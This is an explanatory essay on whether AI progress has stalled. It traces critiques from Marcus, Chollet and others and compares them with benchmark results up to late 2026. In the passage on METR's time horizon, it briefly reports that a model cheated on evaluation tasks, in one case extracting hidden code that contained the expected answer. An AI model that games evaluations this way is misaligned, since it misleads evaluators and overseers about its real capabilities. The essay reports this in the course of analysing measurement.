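In his January 2018 paper, Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He acknowledged considerable progress in speech recognition, image recognition and games, then listed ten limits, including that deep learning needed enormous amounts of data, failed to carry skills from one task to another, couldn't tell causes from correlations, and gave answers that people couldn't fully trust.

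He traced many of these to one weakness, that neural networks could handle new cases lying between their training examples but couldn't extend a rule beyond them. He had demonstrated this in 1997 by training small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so they had never had to produce a 1 in the last place.

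Marcus saw the same weakness in newer systems. One that played the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Another captioned a sticker-covered parking sign as a well-stocked refrigerator. He also cited the SQuAD systems that Jia and Liang had fooled with an added sentence. He described ImageNet as a "very finite world" of about a thousand categories, in which brute force works well, but he did not use its slowing scores in his argument.

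The rest of his case concerned things that deep learning couldn't do at all. People who are told that a "schmister" is a sister aged over 10 and under 21 can immediately say whether they have one, but Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from such a definition. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use it on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He also asked how best to free a rope caught in a bicycle's spokes, and remarked that no training set would provide the answer.

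Other researchers replied within days. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of the NIPS machine learning conference, called the paper disappointing and said neural translation worked better than anything older, rule-based AI had produced. In a tweet reproduced in TNW's *That’s not how any of this works*, he also objected that Marcus had played down ImageNet. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, agreed and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. He said the number of valuable recommendations in the paper was "exactly zero". Yet Synced reports that LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had agreed at a conference three months earlier that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track. The two sides may have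 disagreed more about the remedy than about the pace of progress.

LeCun's distinction proved to be the important one. Marcus had considered learning without labels and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". By the end of 2018, GPT and BERT had shown how much a network could learn this way. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter network trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. Users could give GPT-3 a new task without retraining it, by describing the task and adding a few examples. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 69.0 for BERT, which had trained on the full set of examples for each task.

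OpenAI's report on GPT-3 includes a test very like the schmister example. The researchers showed the model an invented word with its definition and a sentence using it, then defined another invented word and asked for a sentence. The model's sentences usually made sense. The report also supports Marcus's account of the underlying weakness. People who can add three-digit numbers can add longer ones by the same rule, but GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit ones and only about one in ten with five digits.

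GPT-3 also needed a huge amount of data, and it trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments. Later systems were still easy to fool. In 2021 OpenAI found that CLIP would label an apple an iPod if someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it.

Marcus was therefore right about many of the weaknesses, but they didn't stop progress in the way he had expected. His argument assumed that a system would often encounter cases unlike anything in its training data. A system trained on a large part of the web encounters far fewer such cases, since someone has probably written about even his example of ropes in bicycle spokes.

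### Flattening scores in vision

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, came closer than Marcus to saying that progress had already slowed. In December 2017 he wrote that the field had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017" on the problems deep learning had transformed ("vision, speech"). Marcus quoted the remark at the head of his paper without supporting evidence.

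Chollet is unlikely to have mistaken a nearly perfect score for the end of progress. The year before, he had complained about people who claimed computer vision was solved because top-5 error on ImageNet had fallen below 4%. "We most certainly haven't solved computer vision," he replied (Chollet 2016).

For vision, he was right about the recent past. Progress slowed after 2015 even on ImageNetV2, which still left plenty of room for improvement. But the diminishing returns ended when networks began to learn from hundreds of millions of web images.

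Speech is harder to judge. In 2017 Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, a standard set of telephone conversations, which was about as good as professional transcribers. Some of the slowdown there could be because little room was left to improve. In 2020 pretraining again brought an improvement. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 first learned from 53,000 hours of unlabelled recordings, then needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach an error rate of 4.8% on clear recordings of audiobooks.

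Of all these writers, Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, relied most heavily on a test with little room left. In May 2018 Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, used a chart from OpenAI to argue that deep learning doesn't scale. The chart showed how much computing had gone into training well-known systems since 2012. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. AlexNet had essentially solved ImageNet in 2012.
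2. Later image networks took ten to a hundred times as much computing to train as AlexNet.
3. The network at the top of that range, Xception, was only slightly better on ImageNet than the others, so image classification had stopped benefiting from more computing.
4. The systems that used far more computing, such as AlphaGo Zero, played games, in which a simulator can produce as much training data as anyone needs.
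5. Extra computing therefore buys little without at least ten times as much data, and in practice that much data exists only in simulated games.

The starting point is wrong, because AlexNet's top-5 error was more than seven times that of the 2017 ImageNet winner, and top-1 accuracy rose by 26 points between AlexNet and NASNet.

Saturation matters in the third step. Piekniewski himself noted that solving ImageNet doesn't mean solving vision. But if a test is effectively solved, a better network can't score much higher on it, so a small difference on ImageNet couldn't show whether the extra computing had helped with the rest of vision. ResNet-152, one of the networks he considered saturated, still had plenty of room to improve on ObjectNet, where it recognised only 29% of the objects.

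Piekniewski was partly right about data. DeiT, trained only on the contest's photographs, did no better on ImageNet than NASNet. But there was far more data outside games than he thought. Earlier that month, Facebook had published its Instagram network, which scored more than six times as high on ImageNet-A as the best 2017 network tested. He also asked whether a network 1,000 times bigger than AlexNet would give qualitatively better results, and answered "Apparently not". The chart couldn't support that answer, because it didn't include an image network of that size.

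The AI Index also relied on flattening scores but drew a much more cautious conclusion. Its 2021 edition said performance was levelling off on some of the largest vision benchmarks and that researchers needed to agree on harder ones. It did not say that computer vision itself had stalled.

### Products that disappointed

Piekniewski put more weight on self-driving cars than on ImageNet. Nvidia's test car couldn't drive ten miles without a human taking over, according to the latest figures reported to California's vehicle authority. Elon Musk had promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States, but the deadline had passed and the trip hadn't happened. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software spent several seconds trying to identify what was in front of it.

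He was largely right about driverless cars, which took much longer to arrive than their makers had promised. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service without safety drivers to the public that year, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

His evidence of a wider decline was weaker. He noted that Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had cut back from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018, and he read LeCun's move to a new job at Facebook as a sign that companies were losing interest. He wrote that an AI winter was "almost certain" to come at some point, but he couldn't say when. That makes his prediction difficult to refute, but companies went on to invest far more in deep learning than they had in 2018.

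Marcus made a similar argument from the finances of DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions* summarises his 2019 Wired essay, written after the lab lost $572 million in a year. He allowed that the losses might be an investment in research, but suggested that the lack of a payoff showed that deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, was a dead end. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. Its success shows that a lab's accounts are a poor guide to its next result, though it doesn't refute Marcus's doubt about reinforcement learning, which AlphaFold didn't use. Reinforcement learning became important again in 2024, when developers used it to train language models to reason.

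### The cost of the next gain

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president for AI, is often quoted as saying in December 2019 that AI would "hit the wall". He was talking about the cost of the top experiments, which he told Will Knight of Wired was going up tenfold a year. An experiment might cost seven figures, he said, but it would not go to nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". He added that in many ways the field had already hit the wall, although elsewhere in the interview he said it was "still progressing pretty fast".

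Pesenti had been making the same point since the summer. According to Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*, he said in one of his first public talks in the job that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing they could afford for a single experiment. He also said that more computing was still bringing gains, so his concern was that experiments would become too expensive, not that results had stopped improving.

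Nine figures turned out to be affordable. GPT-3 cost more than $4 million to train, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models costing about a billion dollars were in training. Pesenti was right that costs couldn't keep rising tenfold every year. They rose roughly 25-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in a little under three years, or about threefold a year. But he underestimated what companies would pay, perhaps because a general language model can earn money in many more ways than an image-recognition experiment can.

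Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, estimated how much computing further improvement would take. In theory, improving a statistical model by a factor of k takes at least k² times as much data. A deep network also has more connections than there are data points, so it has to grow along with the data, and the computing grows by a factor of at least k⁴. A tenfold improvement would therefore take at least 10,000 times as much computing.

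Thompson and colleagues estimated from more than 1,000 research papers that computing had in practice grown even faster, with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took more than 500 times as much. NASNet had used over 1,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, but better hardware accounted for only a factor of six. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer. On this trend, reducing the ImageNet error rate to 5% would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

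"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" didn't expect anyone to pay the projected cost of further improvement. It predicted that researchers would either find more efficient methods or abandon the problem, and that progress would become much slower if nobody found such methods. Some companies were already avoiding such costs. OpenAI had found a mistake in its training of GPT-3 but left it in because retraining would have cost too much, and a European supermarket chain had given up a system that was markedly better at predicting sales.

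The estimate for ImageNet ignores faulty labels. On the top-1 scores that Recht and colleagues measured, error fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 17.5% with NASNet. If that took 1,000 times as much computing, computing grew as the 7.6th power of the factor by which error fell. But if wrong and ambiguous labels made 8 percentage points of each network's error unavoidable, the avoidable error fell from 35.5% to 9.5%, and the power drops to 5.2, much closer to the theoretical four. A network could then reach 5% error only by learning to reproduce mistakes in the labels, however much computing it used. This is a rough calculation from only two networks, but it suggests that faulty labels account for some of the growth in computing.

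Thompson and colleagues were also too pessimistic about one possible solution, training a single system to serve many purposes, which they considered far from practical. Networks had performed badly on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 when the pictures changed slightly, so they thought a general system might need an enormous amount of data. But CLIP, which had already come out in early 2021, performed far better on ObjectNet and could sort images into new categories without further training. They were right about the amount of data needed, but the web could supply it.

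### The "general feeling of plateau"

Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, said in the BBC's *Researchers* in January 2020 that there was "a general feeling of plateau". The article doesn't give her reasons, but her remark appears in a passage about artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Researchers were taking that idea less seriously because even the best systems still excelled only at narrow tasks. Marcus said in the same article that current techniques "can only carry us so far".

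Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook who had previously worked at DeepMind, said that the advances of the 2010s had come from using more data and computing power, and that this wouldn't work for every problem. He said systems had to "do better with less data" and generalise more.

Several others the BBC interviewed were more hopeful. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, said new problems emerged as researchers solved old ones. He expected researchers to develop more general systems over the next decade, partly by building on methods that had already worked. DeepMind said the field was "only just scratching the surface". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought AI was still in its "wonder years". The robotics professor Noel Sharkey preferred the term "AI autumn".

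The feeling of a plateau is hard to reconcile with the language results of the time. Three months before the article, T5 had closed nearly all of the gap between BERT and people on SuperGLUE. Four months after it, OpenAI published GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each. Kavukcuoglu's expectation was the better forecast, although Grefenstette's complaint about data applied to GPT-3 more than to any earlier system.

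### A stalled field or an exhausted method?

The table gives the basis for each statement and separates claims that progress had already slowed from claims that current methods would stop producing progress.

| Statement | Main grounds | Had progress slowed? | Would current methods run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2017 | Dependence on labelled data | Not claimed | Yes, as Axios reported it |
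| Somers, 2017 | Fragile systems, missing abilities | Not claimed | Possibly |
| Chollet, 2017 | None given | Yes, in vision and speech | Yes, in his essays |
| Marcus, 2018 | Poor generalisation, missing abilities | Not claimed | Probably |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | Self-driving cars, ImageNet scores | Yes | Yes |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Cost | In some areas | Yes, for scaling |
| Rieser, 2020 | None given | Yes | Not claimed |
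| AI Index, 2021 | Scores near a ceiling | On some vision benchmarks | Not claimed |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2021 | Cost | Not yet | Yes, unless they became more efficient |

Chollet's is the best supported of the claims that progress had already slowed, but only for vision between about 2015 and 2017. Piekniewski and Rieser applied the idea much more broadly, just before and just after very rapid progress in language.

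Whether the methods of the time reached their limits depends on what counts as the method. In 2017 the standard recipe was to train a network on labelled examples of one task. That recipe reached its limits in image recognition, and pretraining on unlabelled text or on pictures from the web replaced it. Anyone who had said that labelled data was the bottleneck was right. The broader method, deep learning with backpropagation, did not reach its limits, because all the later systems used it. None of them followed Marcus's main recommendation, which was to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

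Progress also came from scale. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same text, and the larger ones generally did better across a wide range of tasks. This is strong evidence against Piekniewski's claim that deep learning doesn't scale. It also counts against Chollet's argument in *The limitations of deep learning, and its future* (2017) that more layers and more training data could only "superficially palliate" the problems. He reasoned that a network transforms its input through a series of smooth steps, and that most programs one might want it to learn can't be expressed that way. GPT-3's trouble with adding long numbers fits that reasoning, but the gains from scale were more than superficial.

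The new methods and the larger scale also depended on each other. Researchers could not have labelled hundreds of billions of words by hand, so networks could learn from that much text only once there was a way to train them without labels. In early 2020, LeCun said that this kind of training, in which a network learns by filling in blanks, had been a great success in language but not in vision, according to *Meeting of the Minds*. The biggest gains in vision came instead from hashtags and captions that people had already attached to their pictures.

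### What Marcus and Chollet said later

In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus called deep learning "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems", especially recognising syllables and objects, but no panacea. He never called for researchers to abandon it. In Fortune (2025), he recalled that LeCun and Altman had mocked him for repeating his warning about a wall in 2022. He also argued there that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing, were observed regularities that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.

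In early 2025, Marcus admitted that his 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. He thought the essay had held up in most other respects. Several companies had similar models and were competing on price, which he saw as a sign of diminishing returns.

Chollet judged progress by movement towards general intelligence rather than by how quickly benchmark records were broken. At the end of 2021, according to The Decoder's *General artificial intelligence*, he said that a decade of work had brought no progress towards it. "We have nothing," he said, though he also called deep learning's successes transformative in many ways.

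Chollet changed his assessment in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76% on the first version of his own test, ARC-AGI. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance, and said that nobody could have achieved it by putting more computing power into GPT-4. More computing power did still help o3, which reached 88% when OpenAI let it use about 170 times as much.

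## Did MMLU and the tests that followed it repeat the pattern?

MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that researchers turned to after SuperGLUE, partly repeated the pattern. Between 2020 and early 2023, models' scores rose so much that little room for improvement remained. Over the next sixteen months, the best scores rose by only about two points, while leading models gained more than twenty points on a harder exam. But the best-known claims in those years that AI progress had stalled were mostly based on other reasons. One of those reasons, that training ever larger models on ever more text was bringing smaller returns, seems to have been partly right.

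### An exam in 57 subjects

By 2020 language models were training on Wikipedia and thousands of books, but GLUE, SuperGLUE and similar tests covered little of what they could learn there. To cover more of it, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions that students collected from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions span 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

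GPT-3 saw at most five example questions per subject before answering. Its three smaller versions scored about as well as guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. The best score in the paper was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on other question-answering datasets. GPT-3's knowledge was uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. It could spell out the mnemonic for the order of operations in arithmetic but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

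Crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, less than GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used real candidates' 95th-percentile score (about 87% for the medical questions) where they had that data, and made an educated guess for the rest. Hardly anyone could reach 89.8% alone, because it would take a top candidate's knowledge of nearly every subject. This estimate is a far more demanding human baseline than those for SQuAD or GLUE, but it is less certain because nobody sat the whole exam to produce it.

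### Crowding in the high 80s

OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, 42 points above GPT-3. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 88.7%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 88.6%. The last three scores are within 0.1 points of each other, which is less than the chance error of about 0.4 points in the difference between two scores. The five scores together give a value of about 0.75 on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, just inside the "high" band.

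The companies also asked the questions in different ways, and the method could affect the score more than the choice of model. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the usual five examples in the prompt, and 90.0% when Google had it work through each question 32 times and, in most cases, took the most common answer.

Part of the remaining gap came from errors in the exam. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions were missing context, such as one that asks about "equation 16" without giving the equation. In formal logic, the answer key marks one formula as correct and an equivalent one as wrong.

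Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. One answer marked correct involved sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Llama 3.1 scored 57% on virology overall and ranked 16th, but it scored 93% and tied for first on the questions without faults. If both scores apply to the same mix of questions, it matched the answer key on only about 30% of the faulty ones, hardly more than it would have by guessing.

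Errors in the answer key can't explain some of the other changes in Gema and colleagues' rankings. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94% on human sexuality. Corrections to the key could account for that rise only if more than 60% of the questions were faulty, and far fewer were. Perhaps the model had refused to answer many of the questions in the earlier run.

A system that got no credit for MMLU's faulty questions could score at most about 93.5%, and one that matched the answer key on a quarter of them by luck could reach about 95%. Measured against the lower ceiling, GPT-4 had 7.1 points left to gain and GPT-4o had 4.8, so the gap shrank by a third in fourteen months, while the raw error rate fell by only a sixth. Neither ceiling is firm, though, because in professional law and formal logic some models matched the key on faulty questions at least as often as on sound ones.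 Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised those questions during pretraining.

The strongest evidence that MMLU scores understated progress comes from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators kept questions that specialists could answer and other highly educated people mostly couldn't, even with unrestricted web access. In Anthropic's comparisons, GPT-4 scored 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59%. That 23-point gap is ten times the 2.3-point gap between the same models on MMLU. For the later systems tested on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, the gap on SuperGLUE was only two and a half times as large. GPQA Diamond's questions were also chosen by testing people, not by collecting a particular model's failures, so this comparison is less biased than the one with ImageNet-A.

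### Marcus in 2022 and 2024

In March 2022, when the record on MMLU was still far below 86%, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. He based part of his case on scores, citing research by DeepMind and others in which models larger than GPT-3 improved little on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense. A Google team had similarly found that a bigger model was more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also argued that the scaling laws, which predict how accurately a model will guess the next word, don't measure whether it understands anything.

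None of those tests was near its ceiling, so this was a claim of stagnation. It was reasonable given the evidence, but within a year or two it turned out to be wrong about reasoning. He was more accurate about truthfulness, since GPT-4 and its successors still made up facts, though less often.

His argument in 2024 was closer to what a reader of the MMLU leaderboard would have concluded. He took the similarity of competing models as a sign of diminishing returns, as he would again in early 2025. Several companies had matched GPT-4, and none had clearly beaten it. He was right that nobody had repeated the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the GPQA results suggest that some of these models differed more than their MMLU scores did.

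### The reports of November 2024

The press reports of November 2024 were about pretraining, with almost no reference to flat scores on public tests. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

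One suspected cause was a shortage of text. By a common rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of training text. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an AI-written article and so a weak source, puts the public supply of good text at 10 to 50 trillion tokens. If that is roughly right, developers could not have kept multiplying their data as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

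By then OpenAI had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. Developers train such a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out long attempts, and developers use reinforcement learning to make the successful kinds more likely. The model also does better when it can write for longer before answering. Neither method needs a larger pretrained network or more text from the web. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems in a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and o1 solved 74%.

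OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In the published results for GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 54%, GPT-4.5 71%, and o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, 80%. On the olympiad qualifier, they scored 9%, 37% and 87%. More pretraining still helped a good deal, but it cost a lot more and achieved less than training a smaller model to reason, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers.

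So the reports were probably right that the old method was bringing smaller gains, but this again did not mean that progress in the field was about to stop. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability rose faster from 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. It warns that the speed-up may be smaller for tasks whose results are hard to check.

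Pretraining didn't stop improving either. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, perplexity had fallen over time. We can't tell from that alone whether the improvement came from bigger models, more data or better methods.

### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that it made "only marginal benchmark gains" over its predecessor and that many users liked talking to it less. This argument relied more directly on small gains in test scores than any other claim from the period that AI was hitting a wall.

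The size of GPT-5's gains depended on the test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 2.4 points higher than the company's previous reasoning model, o3, on GPQA Diamond, where o3 had already reached 83%. On the main part of FrontierMath, where o3 had scored 16%, GPT-5 scored ten points higher. Compared with GPT-4, it scored about 50 points higher on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI had released several better models in between, so users had already seen most of that improvement when GPT-5 came out.

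METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no fixed maximum, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task on which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. A forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. At that rate the horizon would double in roughly 200 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days and the figure for 2025 at about 135. He had thought a much bigger jump was possible that year and adjusted his expectations when it didn't happen, but he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, with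 no sign of a stall.

Marcus's argument had changed. In remarks to The New Yorker relayed in interez.sk's *Čaká ju koniec?*, he said he wasn't hearing many companies say that the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024, although the newer models scored far better on benchmarks. He was now complaining that usefulness wasn't rising with scores, which saturation can't explain away and better results on a harder test of the same kind can't refute.

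Some months later, Yoshua Bengio also spoke of "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" in an interview with The Guardian. He meant an unforeseen difficulty, and he said stalled progress was the less likely scenario.

### Four harder tests

The table shows how quickly models improved on four tests that researchers built to be harder than MMLU.

| Test | Opening score | Later score | Months between |
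|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% (o1, January 2025) | 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | below 5% (March 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |

Stronger models have come out since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its scores are minimums for the state of the art at the end of 2026. The 39% for GPT-4 comes from the GPQA paper, which used a different prompting method from Anthropic's.

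Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects. Its creators kept only questions that leading models of 2024 got wrong, which exaggerates the early gains, as with ImageNet-A. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology contradicted published research, so scores may level off well below 100%.

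ARC-AGI-2 is the second version of Chollet's visual puzzles, and at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that would take a professional mathematician days or weeks. In 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The two Tier 4 scores are therefore not strictly comparable, since a faulty answer key may have lowered the 2025 models' scores. But the faulty key could explain a rise of more than 90 points only if correct answers had been marked wrong on most of the problems.

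Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% or less to 77% and 97.6% respectively, each in less time than MMLU scores took to rise two points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 35 points in thirteen months, though the best model still got fewer than half the questions right. GPQA Diamond had no room left for improvement by early 2026. Gemini's score of 94% exceeds the 92% ceiling Krakauer had estimated from earlier scores. Stanford HAI found that exams meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

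That has already begun to happen to the next generation of tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which replaces static puzzles with small interactive games, the best score in March 2026 was below 1%. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September with software that OpenAI designed around the model, and 62.7% with the neutral software that the organisers use for everyone. Whether the test counts as saturated depends on which score is used, since the second leaves more than a third of the range.

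### SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, a system gets a program and a report of a real fault in it. The system changes the code, and hidden tests are then run to check whether the repair works. The benchmark is called "Verified" because OpenAI paid software developers to review the problems in 2024, and kept 500 problems after the review.

Stanford HAI says performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Those figures must be percentages of the human baseline, since the same report lists raw scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. The record at the end of that year was just under 81%, only six points higher than in August.

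In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the test. It had audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set, had checks that rejected correct repairs. A system that repaired every fault correctly but failed all those checks would score 84%, about three points above the record. A model could score higher by happening to write repairs in the form the checks accepted, or by reproducing the original repairs from its training data. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

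The developers who reviewed the problems in 2024 had missed these faults, and there is a plausible reason they came to light so late. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a system can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and get the published results. The study found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, including cases where the answer was already in a file. Earlier systems had stopped too early to reach the errors or use the shortcuts, so a test's faults become visible at about the time they start to determine the ranking.

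Correcting CORE-Bench Hard didn't make it useful for comparing accuracy again. On the 39 tasks of the repaired version, the best system scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%, a difference of one task. The software around a model still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one set of tools and 51.3% with another. Nadgir and colleagues also found that systems with nearly equal accuracy differed in cost and reliability, and they argue that researchers should measure both before replacing a saturated test.

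### METR's 16-hour limit

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so it can't level off the way a percentage score does, but it can become unreliable. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. This estimate is good only if the set includes plenty of tasks that the model can't do. According to METR (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

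METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, twice the record set two months earlier. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate's uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee adds that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. A test that is running out of hard items can make progress look too slow, as ImageNet and GLUE did, or too fast.

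METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Cheating can also distort measurements below that limit. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

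The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. A systematic error in those times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. He couldn't test for the possibility that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the trend itself.

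### Plateau claims and results in late 2026

Progress on tasks with checkable answers did not plateau. METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

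Results were weaker on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, the evaluation designs had improved, with METR rating those of the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

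Ten days earlier, the AI100 panel, a group of experts that Stanford University convenes every five years, had made a new claim that scaling was reaching its limits. It concluded that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the largest models cost too much, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). The claims made by Pesenti in 2019 and by others in November 2024 rested on the same grounds, which again didn't include flat benchmark scores. The panel expected progress to continue through better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, which is largely how models had been improving since o1.

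*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the other side's evidence by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast what AI can do at work, but it concerns the level of ability and the speed of the rise, and does not show that progress has stopped.

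OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone was still rising, from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) includes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so these percentages don't come from a fixed test.

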